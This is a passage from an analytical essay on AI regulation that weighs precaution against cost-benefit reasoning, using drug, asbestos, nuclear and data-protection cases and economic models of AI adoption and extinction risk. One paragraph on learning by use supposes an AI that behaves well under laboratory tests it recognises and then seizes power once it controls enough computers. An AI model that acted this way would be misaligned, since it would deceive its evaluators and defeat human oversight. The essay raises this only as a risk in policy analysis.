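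Minneapolis could test the case for monitors by randomly assigning them to some of Waymo's cars for a winter. Researchers would record every time a monitor took over, replay the situation in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed without her, and count the problems she caused. They would also need to ask passengers how they would have travelled without the taxi.

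## What caution has cost and what it has prevented

Because Waymo publishes its mileage, researchers can estimate what society would lose if its taxis were kept off the road. Few technologies have such a clear record, so both sides also argue from history. Supporters of permissive rules point to medicines and crops that regulators held back, while supporters of strict control point to thalidomide, asbestos and leaded petrol.

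### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can block a good product or allow a harmful one, and adjusting a test to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose 100 AI diagnostic programs await approval. Ninety would each save 20 lives a year, and the other ten would each cause 50 deaths. A test that stops eight harmful programs and 18 good ones prevents 400 deaths a year and causes 360. A stricter test that stops nine harmful programs and 36 good ones prevents 450 deaths and causes 720.

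The people who die because a regulator wrongly blocked a product are often hard to identify. Newspapers can print pictures of the victims of a dangerous drug that was approved, but patients who die waiting for a good drug die of the disease they already had, and their families may never hear of the drug. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a dangerous drug than from delaying a good one.

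The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* argues the opposite, that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act come later and are harder to assign to anyone. A factory owner knew at once what an asbestos ban would cost, but workers fell ill decades after breathing the dust. Whether the victims of caution or of inaction are harder to see depends on the harm. Job applicants whom biased software rejects are as hard to identify as patients who needed an unapproved drug.

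### American drugs after 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more safety data. West Germany had perhaps 5,000 affected babies, in a population less than a third the size of America's. If Americans had taken the drug as widely, the United States might have had about 15,000.

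The thalidomide case is strong evidence for requiring permission before sale. But FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had mainly worried about nerve damage, and the news about malformed babies came from countries that already sold the drug. A cautious country can learn from others in this way only if some of them go first.

Congress responded with a stricter law in 1962, although Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old one. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had to decide within 180 days. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

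Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what patients lost because of the 1962 law. New drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year before the law to 16.1 afterwards. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. A rough comparison with Britain supported his conclusion. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

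He then used prices and sales to estimate how much patients gained from new drugs beyond what they paid. If many of the older drugs had been useless, demand for them should have dropped as doctors found out, but it hardly did. For drugs introduced in a typical year before the law, he put the first-year gains at $43 million and the money wasted on ineffective ones at $0.4 million. He estimated that the law cost patients between $330 million and $400 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

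Peltzman's calculation rests on a weak assumption, that doctors soon notice when a drug doesn't work. The government later reviewed drugs that had gone on sale before 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades. Peltzman also left out the law's effects on drug safety, and preventing even one disaster like thalidomide could change the total considerably.

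His result is most directly relevant to AI that needs approval before sale, such as diagnostic software. A hospital can test software on old scans and switch it off the same day, so proving that it works should cost less than it does for a drug. But hospitals might keep using software that doesn't help, as doctors did with ineffective drugs.

### Golden rice

Golden rice has two added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life through ten years of delay, compared with introducing the rice in 2002, even under pessimistic assumptions about the rice's health benefits.

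In the paper's model, the delay makes sense only if the Indian government put the cost of approving the rice at $199 million a year or more. That figure is not a measurement of what the delay cost.

Critics doubt that the rice was ready in 2002. Washington University in St. Louis' *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* points out that after more than 14 years of breeding in the Philippines, the best varieties still yielded less than the same rice without the added trait. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had also slowed the breeding by making it very expensive to develop several versions at once. Both explanations may be partly true, but the estimate attributes the entire delay to regulation. If farmers would not have had a usable variety before 2012 anyway, approval in 2002 would not have saved anyone.

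The same problem arises with AI. Companies often announce products years before they work, so anyone who counts the victims of a delay has to show that the product was ready.

### Closing nuclear plants

Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used a machine learning model trained on hourly power plant data to predict what each plant would have produced had the reactors kept running. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

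World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports an estimate of about 1,100 extra deaths a year from the phase-out. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, which had a higher cost estimate. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, puts the total number of extra deaths at 24,000.

Germany's nuclear shutdown lowers the risk of an accident and reduces nuclear waste. If an accident would cost €200 billion, the closed reactors would need to have one every 25 to 67 years for the lower accident risk alone to offset the estimated cost of the shutdown. Yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests this is partly because people remember Chernobyl but can't trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

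Japan also shut its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that when people used less electricity, more died in very cold weather. They estimate that, nationwide, these deaths would outnumber those from the accident within four years. For the accident, they count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

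That comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Japan closed its reactors to prevent another accident, so the deaths from higher prices should be weighed against the accidents the shutdown might have prevented. The evacuation figure is better evidence that caution can cause harm, although more people might have died of radiation if they had stayed.

In both countries, the harm depended on what replaced nuclear power. Germany would have lost far fewer lives if the replacement had been wind and solar power. A ban on diagnostic AI would likewise do the most harm where patients have no doctor.

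### Asbestos and lead

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and had injured people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, as the European Environment Agency notes. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs.

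Lead in petrol has a similar history. American companies began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly, although public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison people. Lead damages children's brains. As the United States removed it from petrol and food cans, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and 1991.

Supporters of precaution often cite leaded petrol, but cost-benefit analysis also justified strict control of lead. In 1985, with decades of evidence available, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%, after calculating that the benefits would far exceed the costs. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* uses lead to examine whether governments need proof, or only evidence, before they count the costs of doing nothing.

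An AI harm that builds up slowly and has many possible causes could go unnoticed in the same way. If heavy use of chatbots harmed children's social development, researchers might need ten years to detect it and longer to rule out other explanations.

### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency chose asbestos and the other cases in its first collection because governments had ignored warnings that proved right, so these cases can't show how often warnings are wrong. While preparing the collection, its editors invited industry to send examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner then searched for such examples and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms.

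A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the rest involved no regulation, a complaint that ignored some of the risks, or a precaution that created a new risk.

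The most expensive of the four false alarms may have been the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, the government set aside $135 million for vaccines and planned to immunise the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 to offset expected losses from a crop disease that did not return.

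A Scientific Alliance critique published by Cambridge Network reasonably objects that this definition excludes too much. A rule can do more harm than good even when the risk is real, as the German study suggests, but Hansen and Tickner would not count such a rule as a false alarm. They reject the American pause in building nuclear plants as an example because accidents are possible and the plants were expensive, but they don't weigh those risks against the deaths from burning coal. Their figure of four out of 88 also covers only the complaints they found, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules went wrong without anyone writing about them.

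The American regulation of nitrites in bacon shows that caution need not mean a ban. In the 1970s, officials worried that nitrites could form substances that cause cancer, but removing them would have increased the risk of botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Changes across the industry eventually cut the nitrite left in cured meat to about a fifth of its former level while still protecting against botulism.

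### What data protection did to technology firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018, is the closest large precedent for the AI Act. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied its effect on 4.1 million apps, and Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) studied its effect on investment in young technology firms. Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied the regulation using records from a large cloud computing provider.

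| What they measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apps in Google's store | Before and after the GDPR | About a third of apps left, and launches of new ones fell by half |
| Investment in start-ups | EU firms and American firms | 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU |
| Use of cloud computing | EU firms and similar American firms | EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing |

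The app study has the weakest comparison, because the GDPR affected developers all over the world and left no unaffected group to compare them with. Google was also changing its store rules. The investment study has a control group, but investors may have moved money from Europe to America, which would widen the gap between the two without reducing investment overall.

These figures leave out the benefits of privacy. People who value privacy gain when an app leaves the store because it secretly sold users' locations, and storing less data was one of the law's aims. The results therefore show that a broad digital law can change what firms do very quickly, but not whether people were worse off. The AI Act's strictest duties cover fewer products than the GDPR does, so the Act might reduce the number of products by less. But small firms would face a similar problem, since much of the paperwork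 costs the same however few customers they have.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks and restored it after improving its privacy notices and age checks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden ban to compare the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose at the same time.

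A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found a more mixed result. Italy's ban on ChatGPT made experienced programmers less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

These findings are weak evidence of how much harm a lasting ban would do now. The coding tools of late 2026 can do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT could in early 2023, so losing them would probably hurt much more. Companies would also have time to move the work abroad. The study still suggests that a ban on a service available everywhere else is hard to enforce, which reduces both the harm it does and its benefits.

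### Estimates for the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. Organisations using such a system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

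A provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and testing its products. The study behind the Commission's proposal estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. At the highest estimate, a company with 50 products would pay €6,600 per product for the set-up. A start-up with one product worth €170,000 would pay more for the set-up than the product is worth, unless it already had such a system, as makers of medical devices do.

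The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers from the team behind the Commission's study replied that this misused their figures, partly by assuming that many more firms would need to build a quality system from scratch. Both estimates were based on a draft that legislators later changed. Nobody can yet compare the estimates with what firms spend, because the main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

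Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Many of the others may have had no duty to publish, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while his auditors found at least 17 in the same group. When few employers follow such a law, it costs them little and protects few applicants.

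### Collecting the missing evidence

Most of these studies measure only one side. Economists have counted drugs and apps lost to regulation, and health agencies have counted the victims of asbestos, but hardly anyone has measured the costs and benefits of the same rule in the same way. Governments could measure both for an AI rule if they started before it took effect.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives researchers time to take measurements before the duties begin. For hiring software, they could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent ethnic origin, and repeat the test after the duties begin. A smaller gap in interview invitations would be a benefit of the law, and the test would reveal discrimination that no single applicant could detect. Companies could record the hours they spend on compliance over the same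 period. Auditors would have to check a sample of these records, because firms that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. Including similar employers outside the EU would help separate the law's effect from improvements in the software.

Regulators could measure what caution blocks by publishing the applications they refuse and tracking the same products in places that allow them. For example, pharmacy records could show whether patients in Utah who use Doctronic go without their medicine less often than similar patients in a state that forbids AI from renewing prescriptions. Regulators would also need hospital records from both states, because getting medicine on time doesn't help a patient if it is the wrong medicine.

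When more companies apply for an exemption than a regulator can supervise, the regulator could draw lots among those that pass a basic safety check. The winners and losers should be alike on average, so later differences in their customers' health or finances would come from the exemption. But such a trial can detect only harms that appear during it. A five-year trial would have missed most of the harm from asbestos, which usually appears decades after exposure.

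## Weighing harms that cannot be undone

Societies can correct many mistakes about AI. Utah can end a pilot program, California can close its freeways to Waymo, and a hospital can switch off a bad diagnostic tool. But a better law would come too late if AI had killed millions of people, or if a country had scrapped the systems that AI replaced. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, and several have recently applied their methods to AI.

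### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that the prospect of learning more about the land's value strengthens the case for leaving it alone for now, even if the decision-maker does not mind risk. This benefit of waiting is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

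Suppose a government must decide whether to let AI run the country's payment system, and banks could not rebuild the old system once they scrapped it. The AI would bring €1 billion in benefits in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that it brings another €9 billion and a 20% chance that a hidden flaw costs €30 billion instead.

1. If the government allows the system now, the expected gain is €2.2 billion (1 + 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30).
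2. If it waits a year, learns nothing and then allows the system, it expects €1.2 billion.
3. If it waits a year and tests reveal whether the flaw exists, it adopts only a sound system and expects €7.2 billion (0.8 × 9).

The system would pass a cost-benefit analysis that compared allowing it now with never allowing it. But waiting and learning is worth €5 billion more than allowing it now. The option value is €6 billion, the difference between the second and third results, and the government gives up the first year's €1 billion to get it.

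If banks can return to the old system before the flaw does its damage, the government should instead allow the AI at once and expect €8.2 billion. The answer also changes if people can discover the flaw only by using the system, because they would then learn nothing by waiting a year. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument relied on an assumption of "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Economists who study AI disagree about whether this assumption applies to it.

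### Slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can keep its old technology or switch to AI, which improves faster. AI may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. The more capable the AI is by then, the more damage it does. The model assumes independent learning, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

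A sector should switch when

extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss if the sector is stuck

Here *μ* is the probability that AI is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with values of 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5% a year. Even at that rate, because the loss covers all future years, AI would have to nearly double production at the start to justify the switch in a sector where the damage would be twice the output.

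That figure assumes that AI improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old technology. If AI improves by 3.8% a year, no advantage in output is large enough to justify adopting it at first, because the possible damage grows almost as fast as the model discounts the future (4% a year). Under the formula, about 78% of sectors would use the slower-improving AI after 40 years, but only 30% would use the faster-improving one. Full adoption would take about 40 years for the slower-improving AI and almost 60 for the faster one.

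Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress in AI justifies slower adoption where a disaster would cost more than AI produces, and faster adoption where the damage would be smaller.

Companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax on each sector's use of AI could correct both problems if the government knew the damage in each sector. With less information, the government could ban AI in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free, much as the AI Act singles out high-risk uses. These economists recommend a form of strict control even though they count only output and damage.

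### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it, rather than independently of its use. His model has two periods, and wider use of AI in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period, assuming that laboratory tests, where available, fully reveal by the second period whether AI is harmful.

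| How people learn | Can they switch back? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | All | None |
| By using AI | Yes | All | All |
| By using AI | No | 69% | 42% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | All | None |
| From laboratory tests | No | None | None |

If people learn nothing from using AI, it is worth using only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they learn from use and can switch back, the limit rises to about 39%, because they learn what to avoid even if the first period goes badly. If they can't switch back, a limited trial is best at both levels of risk in the table.

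The payment system shows why a trial helps. If a tenth of the banks adopted the AI irreversibly and their experience was certain to reveal any flaw, the expected gain would be €6.7 billion, nearly as much as with a perfect laboratory test and three times as much as with immediate adoption everywhere. An article on the commentary site Project Syndicate recommends running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and making adoption more reversible. Utah's prescription pilot fits this advice well.

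Learning by use fails if the first sign of harm is a catastrophe. A trial with a few hundred patients can show that software renews the wrong prescriptions, but it can't show whether a much more capable AI would seize power once it controlled enough computers. Laboratory tests can also miss this danger if the AI recognises them and behaves well until its release. The case for an early trial is therefore strongest for harms that grow in proportion to use, and weakest for those that appear only above some level of capability.

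### How much risk of extinction to accept

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, and each year carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, so *v*(*c*) is about 6 today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, people should keep running the AI until it reaches 10.

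How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, *γ*. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2.

With a *γ* of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. With a *γ* of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is below 6, so they should not run the AI at all.

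In Jones's second model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI. If they lose the gamble, they give up ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
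| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when *γ* is 2 because well-being then has a ceiling. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited wealth is worth only 7. The value of a longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh the extra years against the years they might lose.

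Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With unlimited wealth and a *γ* of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

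These models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The models also leave out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), adds the option to pause. After a correction to its code in August 2025, the extended model showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

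### What safety is worth

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the economy produces per person each year.

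How much to spend on safety also depends on how far the spending lowers the risk. In one model's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and safety work could at most halve it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable risk. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows these numbers, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, or about $6,900 per American a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In his main example, if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level would be zero.

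Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison suggests the amounts are not absurd, though he accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount for Covid either.

The same arithmetic can support licensing. Suppose a strict licensing regime for the most advanced AI made the economy 1% smaller for ten years, at a total cost of about $8,500 per American. At $10 million per life, the regime would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of distant generations.

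### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares creating AI that far surpasses people to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it would increase their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 remaining years on average, the limit would be 33%.

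He does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, since waiting might make the launch safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay under various assumptions, some of which appear below. The discount rate is how much less people value each later year of life.

| Risk removed each year | Discount rate | 20% risk at first | 50% risk at first | 80% risk at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
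| 10% of what remains | 0% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% of what remains | 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 1% of what remains | 0% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 1% of what remains | 3% | None | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |

In the first row, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, because during another year of waiting, more people would die ordinary deaths than safety work would save. But this simple model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 1 in 130 of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%.

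In more detailed versions, Bostrom favours reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He would base the length of the pause on the results of safety tests. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, good results bring the average launch forward by two years. Although the paper mostly argues for haste, a pause that only test results can end is a form of strict control.

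### Utilitarians on both sides

Bostrom counts only people alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises him for this in *Full speed ahead* and calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future generations count and delay makes extinction less likely.

Suppose delaying superintelligence by a year allows 62 million deaths that the technology would have prevented, but makes extinction 0.1 percentage points less likely. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the lower extinction risk saves 8 million lives on average, too few to justify the delay. If 100 billion future people also count, it saves 108 million, which is enough. A strict utilitarian who counts future people can therefore demand a ban that someone concerned only with present people would reject.

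*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* challenges this argument. If AI that replaced humanity could be happy, a strict utilitarian would have to count its well-being too, so the loss would be smaller and might even be a gain. Someone who insists that humans in particular must survive relies on a humanistic constraint. A utilitarian can still favour delay if she doubts that such AI would feel anything, or anything good.

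Utilitarians who agree about whose well-being counts can still disagree about strict control, because Jones's model supports either reckless or very cautious policies, depending on the value of *γ*.

### Guesses, deaths and rivals

Critics can object that the probabilities in these models are guesses. Jones calls his own yearly risks "completely made up", and Acemoglu and Lensman doubled an estimate from a survey of AI experts. Jones cites a larger survey, of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a *γ* of 2, both figures are above the 4.9% risk worth taking for faster growth alone, and far below the 29% worth taking if AI also halves the death rate. Uncertainty about the odds is not a reason to allow a dangerous system, however, because allowing one also relies on a guess.

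Waiting keeps a society's options open, but it can also lead to deaths that are as permanent as any that AI causes. The number of deaths depends on what is delayed. New treatments need trials before they reach patients, so even a brilliant AI would not prevent 170,000 deaths on its first day. Governments could also allow AI that designs drugs while restricting more general systems, as long as developing the drugs doesn't depend on those systems.

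Pausing an AI launch does little good if a rival carries on. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now and a 5% chance after another year of safety work. A careless rival's AI has a 20% chance, and only the first launch matters. If the pause gives the rival a 50% chance of launching first, the overall risk rises from 10% to 12.5%. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is below one in three.

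Bostrom adds that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or produce paperwork that does nothing for safety. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) also lists competition between countries and cheating on agreements among the dangers he describes. These are reasons for a pause that governments can verify and that ends when tests show the system is safe. They are weaker reasons against requiring a licence for a dangerous use at home, such as letting AI run a country's payment system, because a rival's recklessness abroad does not make the domestic system safer.

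### Estimates that would change the verdict

Better evidence about *γ* would help a great deal, and researchers can look for it in what people pay for safety. If consumption rose tenfold, a year of life would be worth about 8 years of consumption with a *γ* of 1, and 69 with a *γ* of 2. Comparing what richer and poorer people give up to avoid dangerous jobs could show which value is closer to the truth, although people may not treat extinction like a risk at work.

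Evidence that AI was already lowering death rates would strengthen the case for speed much more than evidence of faster growth would. Researchers would have to measure deaths, since a long list of promising drugs does not show that anyone lives longer.

Developers could also record how often small failures give warning of larger ones. If serious failures in tests usually follow milder ones of the same kind, limited use can show people which dangers to expect, which would strengthen Gans's argument for early trials. But if dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow, a trial with a weaker model is poor evidence about the next model, and it is easier to justify requiring a licence before release.

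The speed of safety research matters most where the risk is high. In Bostrom's model, with a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk, the optimal delay is 29 years if researchers remove 1% of the remaining risk each year, but less than four years if they remove half of it each year. If they make no progress, the optimal choice is never to launch. A government that imposed a pause would therefore need to fund safety research and check whether it was reducing the risk.

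## Why societies choose differently

Governments can read the same research on AI, yet they have passed very different laws. Eidenmüller thinks this is because each society has its own deep normative structure, meaning its shared value judgements.

### Predictions from 2017

In *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans*, Eidenmüller predicted that utilitarian states would pass laws friendlier to robots and that other states would feel pressure to follow, partly because they want to attract investment in AI. He also expected that states with different values would struggle to agree on common policies. He thought the first decisions would matter most because a country may find it hard to change course later.

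If states compete strongly for AI companies, however, a law may not show what a society values. A society that cares about dignity might loosen its rules only to stop those companies from leaving. In *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, Eidenmüller makes the stronger claim that a society's deep normative structure determines its crucial choices. That can't be true of a state that gives in to competition, though its values might still shape the details.

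A society can also be permissive about AI in one respect and restrictive in another. Utah lets AI renew prescriptions, as a utilitarian might recommend. Eidenmüller expected utilitarian societies to recognise AI as a legal person before long, but Utah forbids its courts to do so.

Testing the thesis requires a way to identify a society's values without looking at its AI laws. Someone who calls a country utilitarian because it allows driverless cars can't then use its utilitarianism to explain why it allows them. Eidenmüller's 2017 paper does not identify any state as utilitarian. On Oxford Law Blogs, he groups Western legal systems as humanistic and adds that some limit the pursuit of welfare more strictly than others.

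### The criteria in national law

The general tests that officials apply to any new rule are better evidence of a society's values, because many are older than AI. Since 1981, American presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Under a 1993 order, an agency should adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit a right only if the limit is necessary, is proportionate to a legitimate aim and leaves the essence of the right intact. The EU treaties also require precaution in environmental policy, and European courts have extended the principle to public health.

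The table compares these tests with the stated aims of Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI, South Korea's framework law (in force since January 2026), and China's 2023 rules on generative AI.

| Place | Test or stated aim | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal agencies) | Benefits that justify the costs | Agencies must defend the cost of a new restriction |
| European Union | Safety and fundamental rights, with proportionate limits | Bans on some uses and duties for high-risk ones |
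| Japan | Better lives and a stronger economy | Official guidance and investigations, but no fines |
| South Korea | Rights and dignity, quality of life and competitiveness | Duties for "high-impact" AI, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China | Development of AI, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights | Security assessments and registration for services that can sway public opinion |

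The American and European tests differ roughly as Eidenmüller's thesis suggests, but they overlap. A 2011 presidential order let American agencies consider human dignity and fairness even when they could not quantify them. The European Commission also estimates the costs of its proposals. *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?*, by the law professors De Gregorio and Ruschemeier, criticises the Commission's working paper on its proposed changes to data protection law for considering only businesses and their compliance costs.

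Japan's light regulation fits its welfarist aims, but China's rules are harder to classify. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to undergo checks before they offer some services to the public. These strict controls protect the state's authority at least as much as anyone's dignity or welfare. Eidenmüller's contrast between utilitarian and Kantian societies leaves out governments that restrict AI to keep control of public debate.

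Stated aims are also weak evidence because nearly every government promises both safety and innovation. A government's actions when these goals conflict are better evidence, and the EU had to choose between safety and innovation in 2026.

### Europe postpones its rules

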